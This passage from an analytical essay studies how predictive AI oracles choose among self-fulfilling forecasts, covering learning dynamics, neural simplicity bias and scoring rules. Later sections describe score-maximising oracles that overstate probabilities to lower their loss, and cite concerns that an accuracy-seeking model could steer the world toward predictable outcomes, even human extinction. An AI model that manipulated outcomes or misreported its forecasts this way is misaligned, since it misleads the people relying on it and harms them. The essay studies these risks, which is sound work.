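where $\tau$ is a notional time. An equilibrium passes if small deviations from it die out, which requires the eigenvalues of the derivative of $T$ to have real parts below 1. For the founder, $T$ is just $g$, and this is the familiar slope condition, which 0.1 and 0.9 meet and 0.8 does not.

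Sometimes this test leaves a single answer. *Coherence without Rationality at the Zero Lower Bound* (2022) studies economies in which interest rates have a floor, and gives a condition under which at most one equilibrium is E-stable even though several exist. The test is less helpful when the forecast is a single probability. Suppose no announcement can make the event certain or impossible, so the curve of $g$ starts above the diagonal and ends below it. Leaving aside curves that merely touch the diagonal, the crossings alternate between downward and upward, and the first and last are downward. The slope is below 1 at every downward crossing, so two of three fixed points pass the test, or three of five. If there is more than one self-consistent forecast, at least two are learnable, and which of those is learned still depends on the starting point.

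Whether an equilibrium can be learned also depends on the learner. Evans and Honkapohja (2009) describe an economy in which one interest-rate rule produces two steady inflation rates, the central bank's target and a lower, unintended rate. Chen, Joseph and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model*, put neural networks into such an economy, with a target of about 4% a year and an unintended rate of about 0.6%. Ordinary statistical learners can reach only the target if taxes respond strongly enough to government debt, and only the low rate otherwise.

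Chen and colleagues replaced these learners with a simulated household whose networks chose how much to consume, save and work, and learned from the resulting well-being. The networks learned how to behave at either inflation rate under either tax policy, though less precisely at the low rate. Chen and colleagues conclude that any of these states can become entrenched if the household spends enough time near it. The household was slightly better off at the low rate, but networks trained around the target stayed there.

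This fits the accident view well, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because in each experiment the researchers confined the household's actions and starting conditions to a region around one of the two rates. The experiments show that a network can settle at either rate, but not which it would reach if free to explore both.

Not all economists take learning seriously as a description of behaviour. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) reports that Thomas Sargent had reservations about learning rules as theories of how expectations move in real time, but liked them as devices for selecting equilibria. It adds that learning may never converge in a complex and changing environment. *Equilibrium Selection and Closure in DSGE Solution Methods* (2026) mentions other devices, such as Bennett McCallum's proposal to keep the equilibrium that can be described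 with the fewest variables. Economists can use a rule like McCallum's to choose which equilibrium to study, but the rule doesn't predict where learners will end up unless they happen to share it.

Sunspot equilibria are an even closer match for a network's random seed. In Cass and Shell's *Do Sunspots Matter?* (1983), the signal that moves the economy has no bearing on anyone's resources, tastes or technology. The seed is likewise unrelated to the founder's business, but it can determine whether her chance of success is 10% or 90%.

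The founder's oracle could even base its forecasts openly on sunspots, announcing 0.9 in years with many sunspots and 0.1 in other years. If half the years have many sunspots, half of all founders succeed, although 0.5 is not a self-consistent forecast. Someone who kept separate records for the two kinds of year would learn this pattern, because each forecast is stable within its own years, and the records would seem to confirm that sunspots help startups.

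In the laboratory, Duffy and Fisher (2005) found the first direct evidence that irrelevant signals can move markets in this way. The effect required traders to share an understanding of what the signal meant. It appeared when information moved slowly, as in a market that collects all orders and settles them together, but not necessarily in a faster market where traders could watch each other's bids. An oracle avoids much of this difficulty. The investors do not need to see the random seed or agree on what it means, because they all read the same forecast and know what a 10% chance of success means.

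### When the accident is large

How oracles get their starting points matters across many founders, even if a single founder has little reason to care whether anyone aimed at 0.1. Suppose 10,000 founders in her position each consult an oracle. If every oracle has its own uniformly random starting point and uses repeated correction, about 8,000 founders hear 0.1 and 2,000 hear 0.9, so about 2,600 companies succeed, and the total would rarely differ from that by more than a hundred. If all 10,000 use one oracle, which drew its starting point once, there is an 80% chance that about 1,000 succeed and a 20% chance that about 9,000 do. The average is still 2,600, but the actual total will be far from it. If every developer starts networks near 0.5, about 1,000 companies succeed even with thousands of separate oracles.

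Defenders of the accident view can accept all of this, since even a large effect can be unintended. A better test is whether the oracle keeps choosing the same outcome when circumstances change. Suppose an oracle starts at 0 and corrects upward. If the founder asks how likely she is to succeed, it answers 0.1, which gives her a 10% chance of success. If she asks how likely she is to fail, the self-consistent answers are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and it again answers 0.1, which gives her a 90% chance of success. An oracle that was trying to make her fail would have answered 0.9 to the second question.

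Comparing the two wordings would not reveal how the oracle that starts at 0.5 chooses its forecast, because both lead to a 10% chance of success. But suppose her investors became easier to encourage, so that the threshold between the basins fell from 0.8 to 0.45. The same oracle would then end near the optimistic forecast. An oracle aiming at failure would have to change its starting point or its search to keep getting the old result.

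This reply holds only while the starting point and the search stay the same. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any rule for picking among fixed points. Selection among deployed versions could also favour a starting point for its effect on founders. Even without that pressure, the developers are making a decision if they learn that starting at 0.5 leaves nine founders in ten to fail and they keep it there. The oracle still has no aim, and most such accidents may be harmless.

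## The view that the choice leans toward what is simple

The accident view would be wrong if networks were more likely to produce some self-consistent forecasts because those forecasts were simpler than others. When many functions fit the training data, neural networks tend to learn a simple one. This does not imply that an oracle with several self-fulfilling forecasts available would pick a simple future, because the simplicity of a function is different from the simplicity of the future it predicts. "Simple" has a third meaning in arguments about whether oracles will report honestly.

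### Policies, functions and worlds

A policy is the procedure that turns the network's beliefs into a report. Truthful reporting and score maximising are both policies, and one may take fewer steps than the other.

A function maps every question to a forecast. In principle, one could write it down by asking the oracle every possible question and recording the answers. A function that gives 0.4 for every question is very simple. One that gives 0.1 for founders whose names have an odd number of letters and 0.9 for all others takes slightly longer to describe. If the answers follow no pattern, the only way to describe the function is to list them all.

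A forecast describes the world, and some outcomes take fewer words to describe than others. If every startup in a city fails, one sentence is enough to describe the outcome, but if some fail and others succeed for unrelated reasons, a full description has to list them by name.

For a single founder, simplicity gives little reason to prefer one forecast over another. The numbers 0.1 and 0.9 are equally long, a world in which her company closes is not obviously simpler than one in which it survives, and a truthful policy could give either forecast. If simplicity determines her forecast, it probably does so through the function the network learns, because the network uses that same function to answer everyone else's questions.

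### Truthful reporting as the simpler policy

Hudson and Treutlein expect truthful reporting rather than score maximising because truthful reporting takes fewer steps. Both policies estimate how likely each outcome is, but a score maximiser must then calculate what each possible report would score. On past records this extra calculation never changes the answer, so a learner biased toward simple solutions would leave it out.

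In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make a related argument for Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals. They expect its prior to favour honest theories over ones with hidden agendas.

Truthful reporting has the clearest simplicity advantage over score maximising when the report has no influence. In the founder's case, her chance of success depends on the report, so a truthful reporter has to search for a self-consistent forecast, while a score maximiser has to search for the report with the best expected score. Both searches need a model of the investors, and a programmer could write either one in a few lines. Truthful reporting may still be slightly simpler, because repeated correction only requires feeding the network's estimate back into it. But ignoring the forecast's influence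 is simpler than either search. That policy gives the founder 0.4, which is wrong once her investors hear it, so an oracle that took the simplest policy wouldn't be choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts at all.

How much complexity each policy adds also depends on what else the network has learned. If its developers had already trained it to compare options and choose the best, as they do for many AI agents, it could reuse that ability to maximise its score, and the extra step would add very little complexity.

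Even if the argument for truthful reporting succeeds, it leaves the founder's tie unbroken, because 0.1 and 0.9 are both truthful answers.

The Scientist AI researchers' definition of honesty leaves the same gap. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define an honest predictor as one whose outputs depend on its prior, model class and data, and not on how useful the effects of an answer would be. They accept that such a predictor can be wrong if its prior is bad. An oracle would meet this definition whether it told the founder 0.1 only because its prior favoured low answers or 0.9 only because its prior favoured high ones. Although the training objective has a single optimal solution according to the 2025 paper, a different prior would generally give a different solution.

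### From simple functions to simple worlds

The argument that an oracle would bring about simple futures has four premises:

- Training picks a simple function from among those that fit the data.
- It does so even for kinds of question that the data never included.
- A simple function forecasts simple worlds.
- People's reactions make the forecast world real.

By definition, people's reactions make a self-consistent forecast come true, but the forecast describes only part of the world. An announcement of 0.1 determines the founder's chance of success but doesn't describe where her investors put their money instead or what her employees do next. A generative model that writes out a whole future describes much more, so the argument is stronger for that kind of oracle than for one that outputs a single probability.

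Information theory gives some support to the claim that simple functions forecast simple worlds. Write $K$ for the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something, a quantity known as Kolmogorov complexity. If a function $f$ receives the question $x$, then

$$K(f(x)) \le K(f) + K(x) + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $f$ or $x$. The reason is that a program for $f$ and a program for $x$ together make a program for the answer. A short function with a short question therefore cannot give an answer that needs a long description.

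But real questions are rarely short. The founder's might come with her accounts, her business plan and years of market data. A function that copies its input is about as short as a function can be, yet its output is as complicated as its input. Low Kolmogorov complexity also differs from what people usually mean by simple. A short program can print a million digits of $\pi$, which look random to anyone who doesn't recognise them.

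A short rule can produce a complicated world even if it gives the same answer every time. Suppose 1,000 founders are in the same position, and a random half of them ask how likely they are to succeed, while the others ask how likely they are to fail. An oracle that always announces the lowest self-consistent probability tells all of them 0.1, so those who asked about success have a 10% chance of succeeding and the others have a 90% chance. Someone who had not seen the questions would need nearly 1,000 bits to record which founders received the better odds.

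Giving all 1,000 founders the same poor odds would be a simpler result, but it would require a longer rule. The oracle would have to announce 0.1 to founders who ask about success and 0.9 to those who ask about failure. Other questions can depend on the same issue, such as whether a lender will get its money back or whether a landlord should look for a new tenant. The rule would therefore have to translate each question into a statement about whether the company survives.

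A defender of the argument could reply that a capable network already does this translation, since it has to understand the questions to answer them. A rule such as "choose the future in which the company fails" might then add only a few bits. That is plausible, but the rule is short only because of concepts the network already has. For a network with different concepts, a different future might take only a few bits to specify.

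### How strongly networks favour simple functions

The claim about training has much better support. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis studied what they called the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network then computes. They looked at functions of yes-or-no inputs and set the weights at random, without any training. The probability $P(f)$ of getting a particular function fell exponentially with its complexity:

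$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$. Since nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, they estimated it by listing all of a function's outputs as one string of bits and measuring how well the string compressed. They used Lempel-Ziv compression, which exploits repeated chunks.

This did not show that the bias explains why trained networks perform well. Researchers could not change the bias much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by using networks with the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve that each unit applies to its input. Drawing these networks' initial weights from a wider distribution weakens their bias toward simplicity.

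Their main test used functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 128 possible inputs and $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, possible functions. The researchers trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly. Across 1,000 random starts, the networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors when the target function was simple. Both kinds did badly when the target was very complex. The stronger bias could also go too far, since the function those networks learned most often was usually simpler than the target.

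Mingard and colleagues estimate that, even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function when the weights were random. But there are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, and the complex ones were so numerous that these networks usually found one of them. In the strongly biased networks, the probability of each function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, which cancelled the growth in their number, so each level of complexity had about the same total probability.

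The cancellation matters for ties because a forecast's probability is the sum over all the functions that give it, including the long ones. A simple function can therefore be much more probable than a complex one, even though the forecast it gives is only slightly more probable than the alternative. Suppose that a network's behaviour on self-fulfilling questions takes between 1 and 100 bits to describe, and that each length has the same total probability. Suppose also that every behaviour shorter than 6 bits gives the founder a forecast of 0.1, while the rest divide evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. The shortest behaviour that gives 0.1 is then 32 times as probable as the shortest one that gives 0.9. But the behaviours shorter than 6 bits account for only 5% of the total probability, so the network gives 0.1 with a probability of 52.5%.

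### The bias depends on the architecture

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found that not all neural networks have this bias. They measured the complexity of untrained networks by the frequencies in the output, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and its compressibility. The three measures agreed closely. Almost every random network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, computed a simple function, regardless of the network's depth or the size of its weights. With tanh or sine units, larger weights and more layers made the functions much more complex. Making a network wider had no effect.

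They also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its random functions looked like white noise, and it was practically useless for learning. Some bias of this kind therefore seems necessary, but designers can change its strength.

One experiment in *Neural Redshift* comes close to testing for a preference for simple worlds. The researchers gave GPT-2, a language model, random weights and used it to generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The sequences were relatively compressible, and changing the activation function changed how compressible they were. If an oracle wrote out whole futures, a similar bias might make those futures repetitive. But these networks were untrained, and training on real text would correct the bias wherever it did not fit the text. People's reactions would also have to make the repetitive forecast come true.

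Another experiment in *Neural Redshift* resembles a tie in that two rules fit the training data. Each picture showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, and both indicated the correct value. Networks biased toward low complexity relied on the colour, which has a simple linear relation to the value. Networks with a moderate bias toward complexity were best at using the digit.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, found a similar result with pictures that combined a handwritten digit and a small photograph. Either half was enough to predict the label. Standard ReLU networks used only the digit, and did no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. Optimising one activation function for photographs and another for digits shifted the networks' reliance toward one half or the other. But after long enough training, the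 networks still came to rely mainly on the simpler features.

In both experiments, the network was biased toward a simple way of classifying the picture, not toward a particular label. The possible labels were the same whether it used the digit or the photograph, and nothing in the results suggests a bias toward simple labels. The comparable finding for the founder would be that an oracle is biased toward a simple way of interpreting her file, which would not imply that it is biased toward forecasting her failure rather than her success.

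### Transformers and unfamiliar questions

Transformers, the design behind most current language models, also lean toward simple functions. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, measured simplicity by sensitivity. For a function $f$ of $n$ bits, this is

$$I[f] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr_x\big(f(x)\ne f(x^{\oplus i})\big),$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the input $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. A function that always gives the same output has sensitivity 0. A function that tells whether the number of ones is odd has sensitivity $n$, because flipping any bit changes the output. It is about as sensitive as a function can be, even though its description is very short.

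Peters and colleagues trained transformers on strings with some bits flipped at random, but kept the labels of the original strings. Across 3,200 randomly chosen functions, the networks generally predicted the labels of corrupted strings almost as well as possible but failed to learn the function that had produced the labels. To isolate the cause, the researchers chose a case in which a much less sensitive function was about as accurate on the corrupted strings as the true one, and the transformers learned the less sensitive function. When the training objective also included a carefully weighted reward for sensitivity, they learned the true function instead.

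The two functions in this test were almost equally accurate, and changing the bias changed which one the networks learned. This is good evidence that simplicity can decide between similarly accurate functions. LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences, learned neither function and mostly memorised the training data, so the result does not hold for every architecture.

The order in which networks learn may contribute to the bias. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites earlier findings that networks first learn something close to a linear model, then increasingly complex functions. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), a study of networks that forecast numerical series, reports a similar pattern in transformers, which usually learn effects that involve few inputs before effects that involve many. If training stops as soon as the network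 fits the data, it may never reach the more complex functions that fit equally well.

A preference for simplicity within familiar data may not carry over to unfamiliar questions. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to repeat sequences of 2 to 10 symbols. A standard transformer failed completely on longer sequences. "Repeat the input" is a very short rule that fit all the training data, but the transformer had learned something else that worked only at the lengths it had seen.

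On some other tasks, standard transformers varied widely between random seeds in both accuracy and speed of learning. The researchers take this as a sign that the data left the task underspecified and that the architecture's bias did not suit the task. In such cases, the random start determines whatever the bias leaves open, as the accident view would predict. Redesigned activation functions removed the variation, but they generally worked well only on the task the researchers had optimised them for, or on closely related ones.

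*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features that are dependable only in the training data. Such a solution can pass a test on held-out examples of the same kind and still fail once people use the system under different conditions.

| Work | Measure of simplicity | New inputs in the test |
|---|---|---|
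| Mingard and colleagues | Compressibility of the list of outputs | The other half of the 128 possible inputs |
| *Neural Redshift* | Frequency, polynomial order, compressibility | Pictures in which only the colour or only the digit was informative |
| *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* | How much the output varies between training examples | Pictures in which only the digit or only the photograph was informative |
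| *Trapped by simplicity* | Sensitivity to flipping one bit | Strings without flipped bits |
| *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* | None; it compared accuracy and learning speed | Longer sequences, among others |

The network's output did not affect the correct answer in any of these experiments. For an oracle trained only on past data, a self-fulfilling question is less like the training data than a longer sequence is. The experiments make it likely that such an oracle would carry over some simple rule, but they don't show which rule, or whether it would be simple by any of the measures in the table.

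### When the description language decides

The idealised version of the simplicity view avoids these complications by assuming a simplicity prior. Under this prior, a tie-breaking rule 5 bits shorter than its rival starts with $2^5$, or 32, times the weight. On ordinary questions, evidence can overturn this advantage.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe this as a trade-off between two costs:

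$$\text{total cost} = \text{bits to describe the rule} + \text{bits to describe the data, given the rule}.$$

A learner begins with a simple rule and moves to a more complex one only when it has enough data for the better predictions to save more bits than the longer rule adds. On this view, more data should sometimes lead a network to switch from a simple shortcut to a complex feature.

In the founder's case, more data never have this effect. Describing the outcomes of 1,000 founders takes about 469 bits whether the oracle tells each of them 0.1 or 0.9. However many founders ask, a longer tie-breaking rule therefore never shortens the description of their outcomes enough to offset its own extra length.

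The length of a rule's shortest description depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages there is a fixed limit to the difference, because a program in one can begin with a translator for the other. If the translator takes 100 bits, switching languages adds at most 100 bits to the shortest description of any rule. Theorists often treat this constant as harmless because it does not grow with the amount of data.

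Favouring simple hypotheses is reasonable when the data can correct the preference. Suppose a company's chance of success is 0.1 whatever anyone forecasts, and an awkward choice of description language gives the false hypothesis that the chance is 0.9 a head start of 100 bits. Each new outcome favours the true hypothesis by about 2.5 bits on average, so the outcomes of around 40 similar companies are enough to cancel the head start.

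For self-fulfilling forecasts, no amount of data removes the preference created by the choice of language. The rules "announce the lowest self-consistent probability" and "announce the highest" can rest on exactly the same beliefs about the investors. They then agree about what would follow every possible announcement, so no outcome can favour one rule over the other. If "lowest" is 5 bits shorter than "highest" in one language, the prior favours the lowest probability, 0.1, by 32 to 1, while a language with the opposite vocabulary favours the highest, 0.9, by the same odds.

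If the language had to treat success and failure alike, the rules "make success as unlikely as possible" and "make failure as unlikely as possible" would be equally long. This requirement would remove the arbitrary preference but leave the tie unbroken. The prior can break a tie between mirror-image rules only if the language treats them differently, and nothing in the founder's question justifies that.

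In a real network, the architecture, the activation functions and the distribution of initial weights affect which functions are probable, much as the choice of programming language affects which programs are short. Replacing ReLU units with sine units, for example, makes different functions probable. But *Simple versus Short* points out that the mathematical assumptions connecting Occam's razor, Kolmogorov complexity and description length do not hold for neural networks. It discusses another measure, the learning coefficient, which reflects how much of the space of weights gives a low loss. This measure depends on the distribution of the data, so the training records can change what counts as simple. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), an earlier version of Mingard and colleagues' paper, left open whether the resemblance to Solomonoff's prior was superficial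 or profound.

The bias can be real even though it depends on language. A network with particular weights may have a strong and lasting preference for 0.1, and the simplicity view could correctly explain where that preference came from. It is much harder to argue that simplicity makes 0.1 the better answer. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, asks how a fixed bias toward simplicity could help anyone find truths that may be complex, and calls the textbook answers "wishful, circular, or irrelevant". He defends the preference for simple theories by arguing that it minimises how often an inquirer has to reverse an opinion before reaching the truth. An oracle that announces either 0.1 or 0.9 never meets evidence that would make it reverse its opinion, so this defence gives no reason to prefer either forecast.

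## The view that the choice leans toward extreme and predictable outcomes

Simplicity gives little reason to expect a forecast of 0.1 rather than 0.9, but both are far from 0.5. Some researchers suspect that when several forecasts would come true, the oracle will generally drift toward probabilities near 0 or 1 and toward a world that is easy to predict. Either the scoring rule or the instability of moderate fixed points could cause this. The way a network produces its output is a clearer case of inductive bias than either, but it mostly pushes forecasts away from the extremes.

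### Scores that reward overstatement

A score maximiser can usually beat every self-consistent forecast by overstating. The expected log losses below use Heitzig's reaction function for the founder.

| Announced | Her real chance | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.325 |
| 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.273 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.325 |
| 0.95 | 0.933 | 0.249 |

Announcing 0.95 overstates her chances by less than two percentage points but cuts the loss by almost a quarter. Investors respond to the higher forecast, which makes her success more certain, and this extra certainty reduces the oracle's loss by more than the inaccuracy increases it. Most of the theory of scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly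 in 1956.

The size of the overstatement follows from a short calculation. Let $G(p)$ be the expected score of an accurate forecast $p$, where the score is the loss with its sign reversed. For any smooth proper scoring rule, the expected score of announcing $p$ when the event has probability $q$ is $G(p)+G'(p)(q-p)$. Putting $g(p)$ in place of $q$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p-g(p) = g'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}.$$

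The left side is the gap between the best report and the truth. On the right, $G''$ is positive. If the rule treats success and failure alike, $G'$ is positive above one half and negative below it. With such a rule and an increasing reaction function, the best report is too high when it is above one half and too low when it is below.

An accurate forecast makes the left side zero, so it can be the best report only if the reaction function is flat at that point or the forecast is exactly one half. Either would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a smooth reaction function drawn at random has zero probability of making any self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 the best-scoring report. Even when there is only one self-consistent forecast, other reports can score better. Suppose an event has probability $0.2+0.6p$ after the oracle announces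 $p$. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, with an expected quadratic penalty of 0.25. Announcing 1 makes the probability 0.8 and announcing 0 makes it 0.2, and both have an expected penalty of only 0.20.

The same calculation explains why log loss breaks the founder's tie in favor of the higher forecast. Near a self-consistent forecast, moving the report changes the expected score at the rate $g'(p)\,G'(p)$. For log loss, $G'(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has the same magnitude at 0.1 and 0.9, but the reaction function's slope is 0.79 at 0.9 and only 0.49 at 0.1. Raising the report from 0.90 to 0.91 therefore reduces the expected loss by about 0.017 nats, while lowering it from 0.10 to 0.09 reduces it by about 0.011. The quadratic penalty preserves the tie because its best reports are 0 and 1, where the founder's real chances, 0.05 and 0.95, are symmetric around 0.5.

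When a higher forecast makes the event less likely, the slope is negative and the report errs in the other direction. Suppose the self-consistent forecast is 0.7 and the slope is −0.4. Under the quadratic penalty, the best report is about 0.656, which raises the real probability to about 0.718. The report is more moderate than the self-consistent forecast, but it makes the real probability more extreme, so someone who looked only at the oracle's forecasts would draw the wrong conclusion about its influence.

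### How large the overstatement can be

If the reaction function is never steeper than $L$, the formula limits the error of the best report:

$$|p-g(p)| \le L\,\max_p\left|\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}\right|.$$

The maximum is 0.5 for the quadratic penalty and about 0.22 for log loss. If $L$ is below 1, there is only one self-consistent forecast, and the report's distance from it is at most the limit divided by $1-L$. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of both bounds for any number of outcomes. The bounds can be loose. For example, the founder's curve reaches a slope of about 1.33, so the bound for log loss allows an error of 30 percentage points, but her best low and high reports are wrong by only three or four points.

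Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with straight-line reaction functions to see how large the errors get. With two outcomes, they varied the slope from 0 to 1 and moved the fixed point across the whole range. For slopes up to 0.5, the worst error reached the bound under both scoring rules. At a slope of 0.5, the worst error was 25 percentage points with the quadratic penalty and about 11 with log loss. At steeper slopes it shrank, because the reaction function was close to the diagonal and almost any forecast nearly came true.

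If the reaction function is a line with slope $s$, the expected quadratic penalty is a quadratic in $p$ whose $p^2$ coefficient is $1-2s$. When $s$ is above 0.5, this coefficient is negative, so the curve bends downward and the lowest penalty is always at 0 or 1. By contrast, log loss never favours complete certainty unless the event really would be certain, because a wrong forecast of 0 or 1 has an infinite loss.

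The researchers also generated 1,000 random reaction functions with five outcomes and solved 948 of them within the time limit. Using the quadratic rule, they measured the distance between the best report and the true probabilities (the square root of the summed squared differences). This distance averaged 0.100 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. It correlated more strongly with how lopsided the self-consistent forecast already was (0.41) than with how strongly the forecast could influence events (0.31). These were toy reaction functions, so the figures don't measure how strongly real audiences respond.

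Designers can shrink the error by changing the scoring rule, but this makes the penalties for mistakes very uneven. If $G'(p)=e^{Kp}$, the ratio $G'/G''$ is $1/K$ everywhere, so a large enough $K$ keeps the best report as close to the truth as desired. To hold the error to one percentage point where slopes reach 1, $K$ must be 100. Small mistakes near two thirds are then penalised about 17 million times as heavily as equal mistakes near one half, and a network would learn little from the mistakes near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance, and that with three outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The exponential rule also still scores some fixed points above others. The highest probability scores best, so the best fixed point would be 0.9 whether the founder asked about success or failure.

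Here the score itself ranks one report above another, so this is not inductive bias in the sense used so far. Inductive bias matters earlier, in determining whether training produces a score maximiser or a truthful reporter, because the two give the same answers on past records. If training produces a truthful reporter, the scoring rule no longer influences the forecast.

### Learning that drops the middle answer

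An oracle that never compares scores can still end up away from the middle. When an increasing reaction function crosses the diagonal three times, as the founder's does, the middle crossing is unstable, so repeated correction moves the forecast away from it. In the newspaper's bank-run example, the slopes at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are 0.40, 1.23 and 0.64. Only the slope at 0.6 exceeds 1, so learning moves the forecast away from 0.6 and can settle at either 0.1 or 0.9.

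The apparent leaning toward confident answers depends only on the order of the crossings. If they were at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, learning would discard 0.7 and could settle on 0.5, the least confident forecast possible. In the founder's case, learning discards 0.8, which is not a moderate forecast.

If the reaction function has five fixed points, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the middle one is stable. An oracle that learns by correction and starts near 0.5 would stay there. A score maximiser would move away, because under a strictly proper scoring rule, a fixed point between two others never scores best. Testing an oracle with this reaction function could therefore show whether it learns by correction or maximises its score.

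Retraining and score maximisation also lead to different forecasts when the reaction function is a straight line. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that when feedback of this kind is weak enough, the influence of the starting point decays geometrically. In the example with probability $0.2+0.6p$, each round of retraining multiplies the difference between two oracles by 0.6. After ten rounds, oracles that started at 0 and 1 are within a percentage point of each other and close to 0.5. In the same example, the score maximiser announces 0 or 1 under the quadratic penalty.

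Training can end on an unstable answer if it stops early. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that retraining converges only in the limit, so in practice developers stop once the updates fall below a threshold. Near 0.8, the founder's forecast changes slowly. If the developers stop when a round changes it by less than 0.002, training stops at once for any oracle that starts between about 0.789 and 0.813, and its forecast looks as settled as 0.1 or 0.9 would.

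Whether this process is an inductive bias depends on how much one counts as part of the learner. Outcomes cannot show that 0.8 is less accurate than 0.9, since each forecast matches the results it produces. The updating method still excludes 0.8 in the long run, which makes the process an inductive bias under a broad definition. But the method itself does not favor large or small probabilities. The investors' reaction determines which forecasts are stable, and the same network would keep a moderate forecast if they reacted differently.

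### Pulls toward one half

The clearest inductive biases come from how a network computes its output, and several of them favour moderate forecasts. One is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers add to the loss. A forecast near 0 or 1 needs a logit far from zero, which usually requires large weights, so the penalty tends to move forecasts toward one half.

The effect is easy to calculate for the smallest possible network, whose only weight is the founder's logit $z$. Suppose weight decay adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}z^2$ to the log loss. Training that ignores the forecast's influence then settles where

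$$g(p)-p = \lambda z.$$

When the forecast is above one half, $z$ is positive, so the equation can hold only if the founder's real chance is higher than the forecast. That happens only between 0.8 and 0.9, where the difference is at most about 0.005. If $\lambda$ is greater than about 0.0027, no forecast above one half satisfies the equation. With $\lambda$ just above that level, training ends at about 0.11 from every starting point.

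At a forecast of 0.9, a penalty of this strength adds only 2% to the loss. It barely moves the pessimistic answer but removes the optimistic one. The penalty pulls the forecast toward 0.5, but the forecast ends up far from 0.5 because 0.5 lies in the basin of 0.1. Small initial weights have the same effect because they start the forecast near 0.5. Whether this outcome is good depends on the question. In the bank-run example, 0.5 is also below the threshold, and the same drift leads to the forecast that keeps the bank open.

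In a real network, weight decay acts on millions or billions of weights, so its effect on one forecast is much harder to calculate. Developers often exempt the constant terms in the network's layers, and the penalty then pulls forecasts toward the average success rate in the data instead of toward one half. Training can also push forecasts toward the extremes, because a network large enough to memorise its training records can lower its loss by moving each forecast toward the recorded 0 or 1. Such a network may be overconfident about new companies.

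Calibration is the usual remedy for overconfidence. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a probability of 70%, about 70% of them happen. One common method divides every logit by the same number, which the developers fit to outcomes they held back from training. Dividing by more than 1 moves all forecasts toward one half. For the founder, dividing by more than about 1.58 turns a forecast of 0.9 into one below 0.8, and later rounds of learning lower it to 0.1. The same division raises a forecast of 0.1 to about 0.2, and later rounds return it to 0.1.

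Every self-consistent forecast is calibrated, so calibration does not prevent confident ones. If the developers calibrate on outcomes that the forecasts influenced, they find nothing to correct, whether the forecast is 0.1 or 0.9.

Oesterheld and colleagues consider penalties like weight decay an undesirable way to offset the score maximiser's overstatement, because the combined score is no longer proper. A forecaster would then score better by understating its confidence, even about things its forecast cannot influence, such as the weather.

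### From extreme numbers to extreme worlds

A forecast of 0.99 may describe an ordinary event, such as a shop opening on Monday, so a preference for confident forecasts does not by itself imply a preference for unusual worlds. Hudson and Treutlein connect the two by arguing that life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or under the control of a hostile superintelligence. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) raise the same worry about large language models, which they treat as predictors of the world. A model that maximises its accuracy has an incentive to pick a forecast whose outcome is overdetermined, meaning that it would happen even if many other things went differently.

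Only a score maximiser has an incentive to select an outcome for being predictable. A truthful reporter could still bring about a bleak and predictable world by accident.

The strength of the incentive depends on the question. With two equally likely outcomes, an oracle has an expected log loss of 0.69 nats, which it can reduce to zero by making one of them certain and predicting it. With a thousand equally likely outcomes, it can reduce its loss by 6.9 nats. A model that writes out a whole future in detail can therefore reduce its loss far more by making the world predictable than an oracle that gives the founder one probability.

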